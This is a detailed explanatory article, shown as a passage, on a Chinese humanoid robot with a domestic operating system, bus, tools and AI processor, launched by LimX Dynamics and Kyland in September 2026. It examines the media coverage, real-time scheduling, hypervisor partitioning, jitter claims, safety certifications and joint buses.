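# China's humanoid robot with a fully domestic electronic architecture (September 2026)

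## What was unveiled in Yichang, and what is a robot's electronic architecture?

On 28 September 2026 two Chinese companies, LimX Dynamics (逐际动力) and Kyland Technology (东土科技), presented a humanoid robot in Yichang, a city in the central province of Hubei. LimX makes robots, and Kyland makes software and network equipment that connect industrial machines. For this robot, Kyland supplied the "electronic architecture", which consists of the operating system, internal network, software tools and AI processor that link the robot's decisions to its motors. Chinese robot makers have mostly used foreign products for these parts, but Kyland describes all four of its own as Chinese.

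The robot is an example of embodied AI, AI that perceives and acts through a physical body. China Electronics News (中国电子报), in *编辑选择* (2026), describes the field as a closed loop of perception, cognition, decision, action and feedback. According to figures from the research firm IDC, quoted by the financial site JRJ (金融界) in *人形机器人装上国产“神经系统”* (2026), manufacturers shipped nearly 25,000 humanoid robots worldwide in the first half of 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier, and about 78 percent of them went to the Chinese market.

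The four parts have separate jobs. The operating system, Kyland's Intewell (Hongdao in Chinese), divides the computer's time and memory among programs. The network carries commands to the joints and measurements back from them. Kyland's network uses AUTBUS, a standard whose drafting the company led. Engineers use the software tools, Kyland's MaVIEW, to write and configure the control programs. The AI processor runs the neural networks.

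This list of four comes from Xu and Wei's (2026) launch report for the state broadcaster CCTV, *全球首台！搭载全国产化电子架构的具身智能机器人亮相*. It doesn't include motors, gears, sensors, batteries or AI models. "Fully domestic" is therefore a claim about the four parts only, and a robot with imported gearboxes could still meet it.

### The two companies and their robot

LimX took its first investment in August 2022. Li (2026), in *逐际动力全矩阵产品亮相世界机器人大会*, put its July 2026 funding round at nearly US$200 million and its valuation at 15 billion yuan. Li also reported that LimX showed two full-size humanoids, Oli and Luna, at the World Robot Conference that August, along with TRON 2, a modular machine that users can assemble with two arms, two legs or two wheeled legs.

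LimX clearly supplied the robot's body in Yichang, but its software contribution is less clear. ChinaTechNews' *China Deploys First Humanoid Robot Built on Fully Domestic Electronic Architecture* (2026) credits LimX with the hardware and with COSA, its software for the robot's "brain". The companies' own launch text, which Caijing (财经网) printed as *逐际动力与东土科技发布全国首个搭载国产电子架构的人形机器人* (2026), is less specific. According to that text, LimX has three core technologies (hardware, the integration of brain and cerebellum, and COSA) and can use them to offer Kyland a complete machine on which to prove the architecture. LimX lists the same three in its standard company description, *CROSS THE LIMITS*, so their mention in the launch text does not establish that COSA was running on the robot in Yichang.

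COSA stands for Cognitive OS of Agents. LimX Dynamics' *LimX COSA, the First-of-Its Kind Agentic OS for Humanoid Robots* (2026), the company's January launch statement, describes three layers. The lowest layer keeps the robot balanced and moves its body. The middle layer contains skills such as navigation, avoiding obstacles, picking things up and climbing stairs. The top layer handles interaction, memory and reasoning, and breaks long tasks into steps. COSA manages AI models, skills and memories, but it needs an ordinary operating system to divide processor time among those programs, so it is not an operating system in the same sense as Intewell.

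The anatomical terms are generally inconsistent. In January LimX called COSA the robot's "neural system", and in September the two companies used much the same phrase for Kyland's architecture. LimX usually calls COSA a "brain system", but SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the company likened it to the cerebellum. Identifying which program or cable does a given job is safer than relying on these comparisons.

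Kyland, which is listed on ChiNext, the Shenzhen stock exchange's board for growth companies, was already working in robotics before the Yichang robot. In July 2026 it announced that several Chinese robot companies had finished adapting and testing its architecture and that it had shipped small batches, according to Yicai (第一财经) in *东土科技全国产化智能机器人通用电子架构完成适配并实现小批量出货* (2026). The announcement included no customer names. In September Kyland and LimX also helped found an alliance for domestic robot architectures, so LimX is a partner in the project and cannot count as an independent judge of it.

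Neither company named the model or its AI processor, and neither gave a price or production volume. ChinaTechNews adds that they did not disclose the financial terms between them. Both used the word "humanoid", which suggests that the robot is Oli or Luna. It may be Oli, which is 165 centimetres tall and weighs 55 kilograms, because LimX has documented COSA most fully on that machine. But this is an inference, and TRON 2 is still possible, since SiliconANGLE describes it as a kit from which builders can also make humanoids. In mid-November, the English news page of LimX Dynamics had an entry dated 24 September about a tennis robot, but nothing about Yichang.

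No journalist described the robot walking, carrying or picking up anything on stage. The only activity reporters described at the event was a series of tests in which a state research centre exposed the robot to joint damage, a network attack and a computer virus.

### One text in several newspapers

Coverage was wide, but most of it goes back to very few sources. Securities Times (证券时报) published *首台国产化电子架构具身机器人正式发布 为物理AI装上国产“神经”* (2026) at 14:26 on the day of the launch, and a Hangzhou news site carried Xu and Wei's CCTV report at 14:47. The two reports open with the same sentence and share, nearly word for word, the definition of an electronic architecture, the account of the tests, a passage on safety limits for AI and a closing line about a qualitative leap in Chinese robot technology.

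Where the Securities Times and CCTV reports differ, it is often only because the newspaper names Kyland. Securities Times wrote that the robot with Kyland's fully domestic architecture had passed strict safety tests, and CCTV ran the same sentence without the company's name. CCTV also put "it is understood" before the test results, which the newspaper had stated without qualification, and added an unnamed expert's comparison with the human nervous system.

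The identical paragraphs from the two newsrooms must share a source. A fairly safe guess from the wording is that Kyland prepared the text, because the longer version is largely a history of Kyland's products and mentions LimX only as a member of the alliance.

The website of Science and Technology Daily reprinted CCTV's report that afternoon. In the evening, Global Times' *World's first embodied AI robot with fully domestic electronic architecture unveiled* (2026) covered the news in English, crediting CCTV and "the developers" for the main claims and adding an interview with a robotics academic. On 8 October the website of the state news agency Xinhua ran the CCTV text as CCTV News' (央视新闻) *搭载全国产化电子架构的具身智能机器人亮相* (2026), with "world's first" no longer in the headline but still in the opening sentence. Together, these reports count as only one account of what the robot can do.

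The statement in Caijing is a separate text and makes a narrower claim. CCTV reported the world's first embodied AI robot with a fully domestic electronic architecture, while LimX and Kyland jointly announced the first humanoid robot in China with a domestic one. Their headline claim omits the word "fully", although the same statement later credits Kyland with fully domestic technology. If the text behind the CCTV report did come from Kyland, the company put its name to the narrower claim and let the broader one circulate without its name.

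In a second article, *我国首个搭载国产电子架构的人形机器人发布* (2026), Securities Times repeated the claim of a national first but attributed it to the companies. Ziniu News (紫牛新闻) went further than CCTV in *装上国产“神经中枢”，全球首台全自研电子架构具身机器人来了* (2026), calling the architecture "100 percent" domestic and crediting Kyland with developing all of it. Whether either "first" is true depends on what counts as domestic, which in turn depends on the processor and the tools.

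### From the camera to the motors and back

*Introducing COSA 0.5*, a technical report from LimX (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), describes the software on Oli in enough detail to follow a single action through the machine. Suppose someone asks Oli to pick up a cup from a table.

Cameras in the robot's head and wrists record the scene. A vision-language model, a neural network that handles pictures and text together, turns the images and the person's instruction into a compact set of numbers. These represent the objects in view, where they are, what the person wants and what has to happen next. LimX calls this network the slow system. It runs fewer than five times a second, which is enough because the layout of a kitchen does not change from one moment to the next.

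The reach itself needs quicker updates, so a smaller network, the fast system, runs 50 times a second. It takes in the slow system's latest result, fresh camera images and the measured state of the robot's body, and outputs a short sequence of targets for the hands, legs, base and head over the next fraction of a second. If somebody pushes the cup aside while the arm is moving, the fast system can correct the path without waiting for the slow one. The two run independently, so a long computation in the slow system does not freeze the arm.

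In the Chinese industry, a robot's "brain" is the part that perceives and plans, and its "cerebellum" is the part that controls balance and movement. On Oli, the slow system clearly belongs to the brain, and the cerebellum is a third network, LimX-WBT (for "whole-body tracker"). The fast system is somewhere between the brain and the cerebellum.

The tracker is necessary because a humanoid can fall over. When Oli stretches an arm towards the table, its centre of mass moves forward, and the legs and waist have to compensate. LimX-WBT takes the targets from the fast system and computes joint commands for the legs, waist, arms and head together. It runs on the robot's own computer, so the robot does not need a wireless link to stay upright.

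Fu and colleagues end their description at the joint commands, but the steps that follow are common to most humanoids. Oli's joints can move in 43 independent ways, called degrees of freedom, and running a separate cable from the computer to every motor would make a thick, fragile bundle. Engineers instead use a bus, which is a shared cable and the protocol that determines which device may send data and when. At each joint, a small circuit called the motor drive reads its own command from the bus and sets the current in the motor. A sensor measures the joint's new angle, and the drive sends the reading back along the same cable. The tracker then repeats the process using the new readings.

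Each round of reading the sensors, computing and commanding the motors is called a control cycle, and a humanoid repeats it hundreds or thousands of times a second. At 1,000 cycles a second, each cycle lasts one millisecond, during which a hand moving at one metre per second travels one millimetre. JRJ and Ziniu News both give 4 kHz, or one exchange every 250 microseconds, as the highest rate of real-time communication in the Yichang robot. Oli's fast system takes a step every 20 milliseconds, which is enough time for 80 exchanges at 4 kHz. The Yichang robot's control rate may be lower than its communication rate, because the bus can run faster than the program that supplies it with commands.

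A robot needs reliable timing as well as speed to stay on its feet. Engineers call a system real-time, or deterministic, when it finishes its work by a deadline every time, and a system that is fast on average may fail this test. Suppose a controller has one millisecond to finish each cycle. It normally needs 0.4 milliseconds, but once in every 10,000 cycles it needs three. About every ten seconds, the command for the joints then arrives two milliseconds late, and the motors follow an old one until it does. That delay can be enough to start a wobble if the robot is in the middle of a step or has its arm out over the table.

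A related trouble is jitter, the variation in when a repeated task actually runs. Many controllers estimate how fast a joint is turning by dividing the change in its angle by the length of the cycle:

speed = (new angle − old angle) ÷ cycle time

The program usually calculates speed using a fixed cycle time. Suppose a joint is turning at the correct speed of 2 radians per second and the program uses a cycle time of 1 millisecond, but one reading comes after 1.1 milliseconds. The joint has turned 0.0022 radians, so the formula gives 2.2 radians per second and the controller brakes the joint unnecessarily. The 10 percent jitter causes a 10 percent error in the calculated speed, and this error changes from one cycle to the next.

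Jitter in this sense is different from visibly jerky movement, which can also come from the control software. Fu and colleagues compared LimX-WBT with SONIC, a rival tracker that they rebuilt and trained on the same data. On Oli, the average joint-angle error fell from 3.3 to 1.5 degrees, and the joints moved about 11 percent more smoothly by their measure. The tests are LimX's own, but they compare two trackers on one robot, and the gain comes from better training and neural network design, which a better bus can't replace.

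Every step of the reach depends on Kyland's parts. The AI processor would run the neural networks, the operating system would schedule the programs, and the bus would carry the commands and readings. Li Qingdu, the academic whom Global Times interviewed, reasonably describes the electronic architecture as the system between what the AI "thinks" and what the robot "does".

Xu and Wei go further and say the architecture sets the upper limit on the whole machine's performance. This is partly true, since no planning model can compensate for commands that arrive late. But much of what a robot achieves below that limit depends on the AI. LimX's engineers raised Oli's success rate at clearing objects into a basket from 18 to 74 percent by further training on the physical robot, with human experts stepping in to correct mistakes. They attribute the gain to the training and mention no change to the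 operating system or the bus.

### The architecture it would replace

Most robot makers build this chain from other parts. According to JRJ, they usually use Linux and ROS for the software, CAN or EtherCAT for the network, and a main computer from Nvidia's Jetson series or with an Intel x86 processor. Linux is a free general-purpose operating system that also runs most of the world's servers. ROS, the Robot Operating System, is a collection of software that normally runs on Linux and passes messages between a robot's programs. The German company Bosch developed CAN for cars in the 1980s, and Beckhoff, a German maker of factory automation, introduced EtherCAT in 2003. Jetsons are small computers with a graphics processor for running neural networks.

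Robot makers can keep some parts of this conventional architecture and replace others. According to CCPIT's *China advances embodied intelligence with self-reliant AI infrastructure* (2026), the Shanghai company MScape offers one line of robot computers with Nvidia chips, for compatibility, and another with Chinese chips. Kyland, by contrast, is selling a replacement for all the layers at once.

The case against the conventional parts comes from their competitor, Kyland, and from newspapers that repeat its arguments. Ziniu News concedes that the foreign products are mature but says they have three inherent faults: weak real-time performance, security gaps, and a split between intelligence and control, so the body cannot keep up with the AI's fast computation. Securities Times lists corresponding advantages of Kyland's design: control and AI run on a common deterministic base, vision and movement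 coordinate within milliseconds, and the lowest level of motion control responds within microseconds. It also lists the integration of industrial protocols and a new internal safety mechanism.

These criticisms came without measurements of a conventional robot at the same task, and they do not apply equally to every part. The complaint about weak real-time performance is fair for a standard Linux installation, which its developers tuned for good average speed, but odd for EtherCAT, which Beckhoff designed for machines that must exchange data every fraction of a millisecond. The security complaint is stronger for CAN, because the basic protocol has no way to check who sent a message, and a device that gains access to the cable can imitate another. Fu and colleagues reported in July that LimX-WBT met its real-time deadlines on the humanoid Oli, but they did not say which operating system or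 bus it ran on, so the result does not support either side.

The complaint about the split between intelligence and control is the most concrete, because it concerns a design decision. Many robots run their neural networks on one computer and motion control on another, with a link between them. This prevents a busy or crashing AI program from disrupting the balance controller, but every target for the arm has to cross the link before the body can act on it. Kyland proposes to run both on one computer while still keeping them separate.

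## How can AI and motion control share one computer?

A processor core runs one program at a time. A balance controller such as LimX-WBT needs a core for only a fraction of a millisecond, but at fixed moments. A vision-language model can finish slightly early or late without harm, but it uses nearly all the available processor time and memory. On an ordinary computer, the model will sometimes delay the controller, and engineers can prevent some of these delays much more easily than others.

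### How one program delays another

The scheduler is the part of an operating system that chooses which program each core runs next. Standard Linux divides processor time fairly among programs, so a controller may have to wait at the start of its cycle while the core runs a neural network. Engineers can give the controller a higher priority, and the scheduler will then interrupt the network to run it.

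This usually works, but a well-known problem can leave a high-priority program waiting for a lower-priority one. For example, a low-priority logging program might lock a table of joint angles while copying it, so that the controller has to wait for the table. If the neural network, which has medium priority, then interrupts the logger, the controller has to wait for the network as well. The standard solution is priority inheritance, which gives the logger the controller's priority until it releases the lock. KLG Smartec, which markets Intewell, lists this feature in its specification, and real-time Linux has it too.

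Interrupts cause further delays. When a camera delivers a picture or a network card receives data, the device sends the processor an interrupt, and a core pauses its current work to respond. Standard Linux handles interrupts before any program, however urgent, and a robot with several cameras produces a steady stream of them.

Giving the controller its own core removes most of this competition, but work on one core can still delay work on another. For example, when Linux changes a program's memory layout, it may have to interrupt other cores to make them discard outdated records of that layout. *Interference-free Operating System* (2024) covers six years of work on such problems in openEuler, a Linux distribution that Huawei started. In one test, the longest wake-up delay was 8.7 times as long in standard Linux as in openEuler, and 4.0 times as long in real-time Linux. Real-time Linux evidently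 leaves some interference, and openEuler's developers removed much of it while still using Linux.

Memory is the hardest part to separate. Processors keep recently used data in small, fast stores called caches, and all the cores usually share the largest one. A neural network with a billion two-byte parameters occupies two gigabytes, far more than this cache can hold, so running it keeps pushing the controller's data out. Reading from a shared cache takes roughly 10 nanoseconds, and reading from main memory takes roughly 100. A controller that makes 1,000 reads one after another would therefore spend about 100 microseconds on them instead of 10 if its data had been pushed out.

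The cores also share the channels to main memory, and on many robot computers the graphics processor uses them too. While a network's parameters are streaming through these channels, the controller's reads take even longer. Raising the controller's priority doesn't help, because the scheduler doesn't control the order of memory requests.

### The second computer and its price

The usual remedy is to run AI and motion control on separate computers, an arrangement Kyland criticises. Intel says industry typically uses at least two computers, one for real-time work and one running Linux or Windows for everything else. Each has its own cache and memory, so the two workloads also don't compete for memory.

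A second computer adds a processor, memory, a power supply and cooling, which a walking robot has to carry and power from its battery. Engineers must also maintain two software systems and the link between them. KrASIA's *China launches Intewell OS for robots* reports that Kyland launched the robot version of Intewell on 29 May 2025, and gives lower cost and power use as the reason for putting motion control and AI on a single chip.

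*人形机器人战略制高点，国产操作系统迎来“逆袭”时刻*, a research note by Meng (2025) for the brokerage Kaiyuan Securities, reported two months earlier that Kyland expected the plan to cut the cost of a robot's electronic architecture by about half and its power use by more than 60 percent. These were targets, and Meng gives no starting price or wattage. Both look high if the only change is removing one board. If the AI computer draws 60 watts and the motion computer 15, removing the motion computer saves at most 20 percent of the power. The rest of the saving would have to come from a more efficient AI chip, or from starting with a robot that had more computers.

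Sharing one computer also means that if the processor or its power supply fails, the robot loses perception and balance at the same time, and software cannot fix this.

### Intewell's approach, step by step

The kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware. In Linux it includes the device drivers, the file system and the network software, so a bug in a camera driver can overwrite the memory of an unrelated program or stop the whole machine. Intewell has a microkernel, which contains only essentials such as scheduling, memory protection and message passing. Drivers run outside it like ordinary programs. Meng explains that if a driver fails, the kernel keeps running and can restart it.

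KLG Smartec says Intewell's kernel has under 10,000 lines of code. Linux has tens of millions, although most are drivers that a given robot doesn't need. A small kernel is easier to check, and isolation prevents many attacks. Chen (2024), presenting Huawei's microkernel at a systems conference, estimated that proper isolation could have avoided about 70 percent of 1,000 Linux vulnerabilities from the previous four years. Huawei and Kyland both have microkernels to promote, but the argument is old, and many researchers with no product to sell accept it.

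However, a walking robot can still fall when a driver fails, even if the kernel keeps running. If the driver for the joint network takes 50 milliseconds to restart, the joints miss 200 exchanges at 4 kHz, and a robot in the middle of a step may already be falling when the driver returns. Whether it stays up depends on what the motor drives do in the meantime.

The hypervisor runs on top of the microkernel and is software that lets one computer run several operating systems while keeping them apart. According to KLG Smartec, Intewell can host up to 20 real-time systems and three general-purpose ones, such as Linux and Windows. A developer uses a graphical tool to create each system and assign its resources.

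The launch reports do not describe how the computer in Yichang is divided, but the German software company acontis, which sells a similar product, documents the method. Its *Introduction into Real-time Hypervisor Technology* explains that each part of the divided machine works like a small computer with its own processor cores, memory and devices. According to its *Hardware Partitioning*, the first real-time system gets the last core by default, along with memory and devices that no other system may use.

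On an eight-core robot computer, an engineer might give six cores, the cameras and the AI accelerator to Linux, which would run ROS and the large neural networks. The real-time system would get the other two cores, a fixed block of memory and the connection to the joints, and it would run the balance controller. A runaway program in Linux could then use all six Linux cores without taking processor time from the controller.

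Giving each system direct access to its devices matters for timing. Some hypervisors instead imitate the hardware in software, so every request passes through an extra layer. The maker of the competing RTS hypervisor told RoboticsTomorrow that this layer adds delay and jitter. The drawback of direct access is that two systems can't share a device assigned to one of them. acontis notes that even the separate functions of a multifunction card must typically all go to the same system.

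The last step is to let the AI and the motion controller communicate. Intewell does this with a "virtual data bus", which moves data between systems within the computer and is separate from the cable to the joints. Usually, the AI program writes its latest target into shared memory, and the controller reads it at the start of each cycle. If no new target has arrived, the controller doesn't wait for one but continues with the old target or brings the robot to a stable stance.

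Although Kyland sells the architecture as a complete replacement, Linux and ROS can therefore remain as guests in the product Meng describes, without direct control of the motors. Meng lists three packages that Kyland offers to robot makers: Intewell alone, Intewell with ROS, and Intewell with ROS and an AI framework.

### "Separation and integration"

Control and AI have separate cores, memory areas and operating systems, but they share a chip and can exchange data without a cable between two computers. Securities Times's launch report called this 隔离融合, or "separation and integration", which Ziniu News paraphrased as letting AI decisions and motion control run independently while cooperating closely. In CNFOL's *自主可控践行科技报国，物理AI筑牢安全底座* (2026), a company text from November, Kyland attributes the system's safe operation partly to "partition isolation".

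Partitioning therefore strongly protects the controller's processor time and its data, which a fault in Linux should not be able to corrupt. It protects memory speed less well, because an ordinary partition does not divide the shared cache or the channels to main memory.

Other software on a computer can affect the timing of a control program even when the program has its own processor core. *LITHE* (2026) tested a control program that ran 1,000 times a second on an ordinary Linux computer. The program had a reserved core and checked the clock continuously instead of sleeping between cycles. Heavy numerical software on the other cores did not interrupt the reserved core, and the start of each cycle varied by less than 3.11 microseconds. The variation grew when a compiler ran on another core. *LITHE* attributes this to competition for memory bandwidth, which persists when the core is isolated.

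A delay of a few microseconds is harmless at 1,000 cycles a second, but a compiler is a much lighter load than a large neural network. The most important measurement for Kyland's design is how much the delay grows when a vision-language model runs beside the controller, and the published accounts of the Yichang robot don't include it.

Developers can limit the damage by reserving part of the cache for the controller. They can also have the hypervisor reserve memory bandwidth for critical software, the method *H-MBR* (2025) describes. KLG Smartec's specification for Intewell lists neither feature, although Kyland may have added them since. The partitions also share the processor's heat. A processor that overheats under an AI load lowers its clock speed, which may also slow the controller's cores.

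"AI" and "control" also overlap, because Oli's balance controller is itself a neural network. If it is small enough to run on an ordinary core, it can run in the real-time system. If it needs the accelerator, and Linux controls the accelerator, its timing again depends on Linux and on whatever else the accelerator is computing. The claim of a common deterministic base for control and AI could mean that Kyland has solved this timing problem, or only that both run on Intewell, and the two would give a robot very different guarantees.

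### New product, established method

Real-time and general-purpose systems have shared computers for a long time. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues surveyed the technique in China and abroad in *实时嵌入式双操作系统架构研究综述* (2018), eight years before the Yichang launch. They gave the same motive, that industrial and aerospace machines needed both strict timing and the rich functions of a general-purpose system.

In 2022, four years before the launch, the Chinese automation company Sinsegye released MetaOS, a product close to Kyland's combination of AI and control. Song's *工智机产品使用Xenomai在算控一体场景的应用* describes a real-time domain for motion control and a completely isolated one for AI and machine vision, which exchange data through shared memory. If the desktop system crashes, the machine keeps running. But Sinsegye built the real-time side from Linux and Xenomai, an open-source real-time extension, so MetaOS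 would not count as a replacement for Linux.

The foreign products closest to Intewell are QNX, from Canada, and PikeOS, from the German company SYSGO. Both combine a microkernel with a hypervisor. The table compares them with the software that most robot makers use.

| System | What it is | How it protects the controller's timing | Linux and ROS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux with PREEMPT_RT | General-purpose system with a real-time option | Priorities, interruptible kernel code, reserved cores | Runs ROS directly |
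| ROS 2 | Messaging and tools for robot programs | Depends on the operating system beneath it | Usually runs on Linux |
| QNX | Microkernel real-time system with a hypervisor | Real-time scheduling, isolation of faults | ROS and ROS 2 run on it directly |
| PikeOS | Microkernel real-time system with a hypervisor | Fixed time slices, separate memory, divided cache | Linux runs as a guest |
| Intewell | Microkernel real-time system with a hypervisor | Priority and timed scheduling, separate systems | Linux and ROS run as guests |

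PREEMPT_RT, the real-time option of Linux, makes most of the kernel interruptible and turns most interrupt handling into ordinary tasks with priorities, so that an urgent program can run first. It began as a separate set of changes and joined the main Linux kernel in 2024. Red Hat, which sells a commercial Linux, now tells humanoid makers that control and AI can share the same chip without the control system losing its timing guarantees. This is also the central promise of Kyland, which wants to displace Linux.

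The operating system, not ROS 2, schedules the processor, so the same ROS program can have good timing on one operating system and poor timing on another. In *Foundational Software Solutions for Robotic Systems*, QNX offers ROS 2 on a real-time operating system, together with the AI frameworks TensorFlow and PyTorch, so a robot maker could already replace Linux and keep ROS.

PikeOS is an example of thorough separation. According to SYSGO's *RTOS & Hypervisor*, its design derives from ARINC 653, a standard for dividing aircraft computers among programs of different importance. Each partition gets guaranteed time slices, and lower-priority software can use any time left over. PikeOS also divides the cache, mainly to stop one partition from spying on another through timing, and blocks devices from writing to memory not assigned to them.

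Kyland's contribution is a Chinese-owned system of this type for robots, sold with a matching bus, tools and processor. This could matter a great deal to a manufacturer worried about losing access to QNX or PikeOS. The system uses a well-tried design to run AI beside control, and good results with similar systems abroad are some reason to expect it to work.

### What 30 microseconds would mean

The best-known figures for Intewell's timing come from a table in Meng's note. The table lists a maximum jitter of 30 microseconds for Intewell, 35 for VxWorks (an American real-time system), 35 for a real-time extension of Windows, and 200 for real-time Linux. Meng credits the figures to an electronics news site and a 2025 robotics conference, but doesn't give the processor, workload or length of test. In the same note, Meng recommends Chinese robot operating systems to investors and names Kyland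 as one of two companies likely to benefit. The note includes the usual warning that the brokerage may have business with companies it covers.

If the figures are right, their importance depends on the length of the control cycle.

| Maximum jitter | Share of a 1 ms cycle | Time left | Share of a 250 µs cycle | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 µs (Intewell) | 3% | 970 µs | 12% | 220 µs |
| 35 µs (VxWorks) | 3.5% | 965 µs | 14% | 215 µs |
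| 200 µs (real-time Linux) | 20% | 800 µs | 80% | 50 µs |

At 1,000 cycles a second, a controller that needs 400 microseconds per cycle meets its deadline on any of the three. At 4,000 cycles a second, a controller that needs 150 microseconds has time to spare on Intewell but could miss its deadline by up to 100 microseconds on real-time Linux.

Late readings also distort the calculated joint speed. If a joint turns at 2 radians per second and the program reads its position every millisecond, a reading that is 200 microseconds late, followed by one on time, gives calculated speeds of 2.4 and then 1.6 radians per second. A 30-microsecond delay gives 2.06 and 1.94. With a 250-microsecond cycle, the 30-microsecond delay gives 2.24 and 1.76, while the 200-microsecond delay gives 3.6 and 0.4, which no controller could use without correction. Engineers can avoid most of this error by recording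 the time of each reading and dividing by the true interval, but they can't correct a late command this way.

So a real difference between 30 and 200 microseconds would matter at the 4 kHz rate Kyland advertises, and much less at 1 kHz. The difference between Intewell and VxWorks is too small to matter at either, and it may not exist. Jitter has more than one definition. *GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems* (2026), a study of the timing of AI computations on Nvidia hardware, uses the gap between the slowest and fastest response:

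jitter = longest response time − shortest response time

The usual Linux test program, cyclictest, instead records how long after its programmed wake-up time a task resumes, as *From Tracepoints to Timeliness* (2025) explains. If a system's delays range from 5 to 35 microseconds, its jitter is 30 microseconds by the first method, and its longest delay is 35 by the second. Meng's table could therefore list 30 for one system and 35 for another that performs identically.

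Independent tests suggest that the longest delays in real-time Linux are about 200 microseconds on a cheap computer under heavy load. *Scheduling Analysis of UAV Flight Control Workloads on PREEMPT_RT Linux* (2026) reports such tests on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small hobby computer. With PREEMPT_RT, the longest delays were 182, 197 and 224 microseconds, depending on the scheduling method. On standard Linux, the same three methods gave 472, 443 and 1,848 microseconds, and the default scheduler exceeded 9,400. Real-time Linux easily met the drone control loop's deadline of 4,000 microseconds, but on the same computer, delays this long would leave almost no time for calculation in a 250-microsecond cycle.

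The result from *LITHE*, under 3.11 microseconds, is about 70 times better than the worst of these. The two tests are not directly comparable, because one measured a program waking from sleep on a loaded machine and the other measured a program that never slept and occupied a whole core. But a humanoid's computer has cores to spare, so its designers can choose the second method. Sinsegye advertised jitter below 30 microseconds at a 125-microsecond cycle with its Linux-based MetaOS, which is as good as Intewell's figure.

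Other suppliers' figures are no easier to compare. IntervalZero's *MaxRT wRTOS* (2026), a brochure for a real-time system that runs beside Windows, advertises a response to interrupts within 10 microseconds. Meng's own note lists a task delay of no more than 3 microseconds for KaihongOS, a Chinese rival that the robot maker Leju uses. That is a tenth of Intewell's figure, but it doesn't show that KaihongOS is ten times better.

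Kyland's figure is believable for this type of real-time system. The comparison with Linux is much weaker, because the table presents 200 microseconds as a property of real-time Linux in general, when it describes only one kind of set-up. A fair test would run both systems for days on the same processor, with the same neural network running alongside. Chinese industry may eventually agree on such a test. In November 2026 Kyland, Huawei and 12 other organisations began setting up a standards group for industrial operating systems under the industry ministry, according to e-works' *东土科技发起筹建工信部工业操作系统标准工作组并亮相2026工业操作系统大会*.

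### What the safety certificates cover

Functional safety is the engineering discipline of keeping a machine safe when its parts or software fail. Its general standard, IEC 61508, has four safety integrity levels, SIL 1 to SIL 4, and each higher level requires stronger evidence that a dangerous failure is unlikely. Cars, railways and medical devices have related standards with their own scales.

Meng describes Intewell as the only Chinese system with top-level certification in four fields. The levels claimed for it are SIL 3 under IEC 61508, ASIL D for cars (ISO 26262), SIL 4 for railway software (EN 50128) and Class C for medical software (IEC 62304). SIL 3 is one level below the top of its scale, but High Integrity Systems, which makes a competing product, calls it the highest level possible for software on its own. Suppliers disagree about that limit, and Cox (2025) reported in *Functional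 Safety Made Simple* that RTOSX KERNEL had reached SIL 4.

These are respectable levels, and they would give Intewell a real advantage over ordinary Linux. Red Hat was aiming to certify its Linux for cars to ASIL B, two steps below ASIL D, according to exida's *Red Hat Reaches Key Milestone in Push to Functional Safety Certification* (2025). Internationally, Intewell's levels are less unusual. QNX lists certification under the same four standards at the same levels, and the maker of RTOSX lists the same except for a higher level under IEC 61508.

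Intewell's certificates are harder to check than its foreign competitors'. Meng's text does not name the body that issued them, and Securities Times mentioned only "rich" international certification at the launch. SYSGO's *Safety Certification*, by contrast, names TÜV SÜD as the company's certifier, and QNX links to its certificates from its product page. Intewell's certificates may be registered under Kedong, a Kyland subsidiary. KLG Smartec credits Kedong with developing Winux-RT, a product whose description is almost identical to Intewell's.

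One public Kyland certificate, the *Certificate of Conformity* (2023) from the French testing laboratory LCIE, covers the company's product development process under the cybersecurity standard IEC 62443-4-1. It provides no evidence about whether Intewell meets SIL 3.

The exact scope matters because a certificate applies to a particular version of the software and often to a type of processor. Electronic Specifier's *New safety certifications for PikeOS 5.1.3* gives the version and processor types for PikeOS, and adds that the certification includes the function that lets Linux run as a guest. This last detail is critical for Kyland's robot, because if Intewell's certificates cover the microkernel but not the hypervisor, they don't cover the barrier between the AI and the motion controller.

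Even a certificate with the right scope would leave most of the robot unexamined. Safety engineers certify an operating system "out of context", meaning that they assess it against assumptions about its use. CentOS, the community Linux project linked to Red Hat, says that in cars the certificate covers only the operating system, while the chip supplier has to certify the hardware and the carmaker has to certify the combination in the vehicle. QNX makes the same distinction for robots, saying that a certified operating system reduces the work of certifying the finished machine.

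For a humanoid, that remaining work is large. An operating system can run a balance controller on time in every cycle, yet the robot can still drive an arm into somebody's face if the controller miscalculates or a sensor reading is wrong. The robot's maker has to list such hazards, decide how quickly the machine must react to each, and show that the sensors, software, motor drives and brakes together meet those times reliably enough. Many factory machines can be made safe by cutting the power, but a standing humanoid would fall over, so its designers need a safe state that keeps some of the motors and their control software running.

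## How do commands reach the joints in time?

A controller that finishes its calculation on time still has to get the result to the motors, usually over a bus that several joints share. If two devices transmit on the same wires at once, their signals mix and the receivers can't use either. CAN, EtherCAT and AUTBUS prevent this with different rules, which largely determine how many joints one cable can serve and how often.

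### CAN and priority

Every message on a CAN cable begins with an identifier, and a lower number means a higher priority. Suppose a knee's motor drive, with identifier 0011, and the battery monitor, with identifier 0100, start transmitting at the same time. (Real identifiers have at least 11 bits.) Both send a 0 first, so neither detects a conflict. The knee's drive then sends another 0 while the battery monitor sends a 1. On a CAN cable a 0 overrides a 1, so the battery monitor reads back a 0, stops, and tries again later. The knee's message continues without damage or delay.

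This works without a central clock and needs only cheap electronics, but it restricts speed. All the devices must compare each bit at the same moment, so a bit has to last long enough for a signal to cross the cable and return. Classic CAN is therefore limited to 1 Mbit/s. Its messages carry at most 8 bytes of data, and roughly half of each message is the identifier, error checks and spacing. An urgent command may also have to wait up to 135 microseconds for a message already on the cable to finish, and on a busy line a low-priority message may wait much longer.

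In *为机器人设计具有确定性的可扩展以太网主干网*, a design note from the American chip maker Texas Instruments, Deshpande, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) give typical round trips of 2 to 10 milliseconds for CAN, which they consider too slow for balance. They assume the classic 1 Mbit/s version. A newer version, CAN FD, carries up to 64 bytes per message and sends the data part several times faster, so it is the fairer comparison for a robot designed today.

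### EtherCAT's passing frame

On an EtherCAT network, only the main computer starts a transmission, so messages from different joints can't collide. The computer sends one long frame with a place in it for each joint, and the frame passes from joint to joint down the arm or leg. A chip in each joint reads that joint's command and writes in its latest reading while the bits are still moving through, so no joint has to receive the whole frame before passing it on. The last joint sends the frame back to the computer with all the readings in it.

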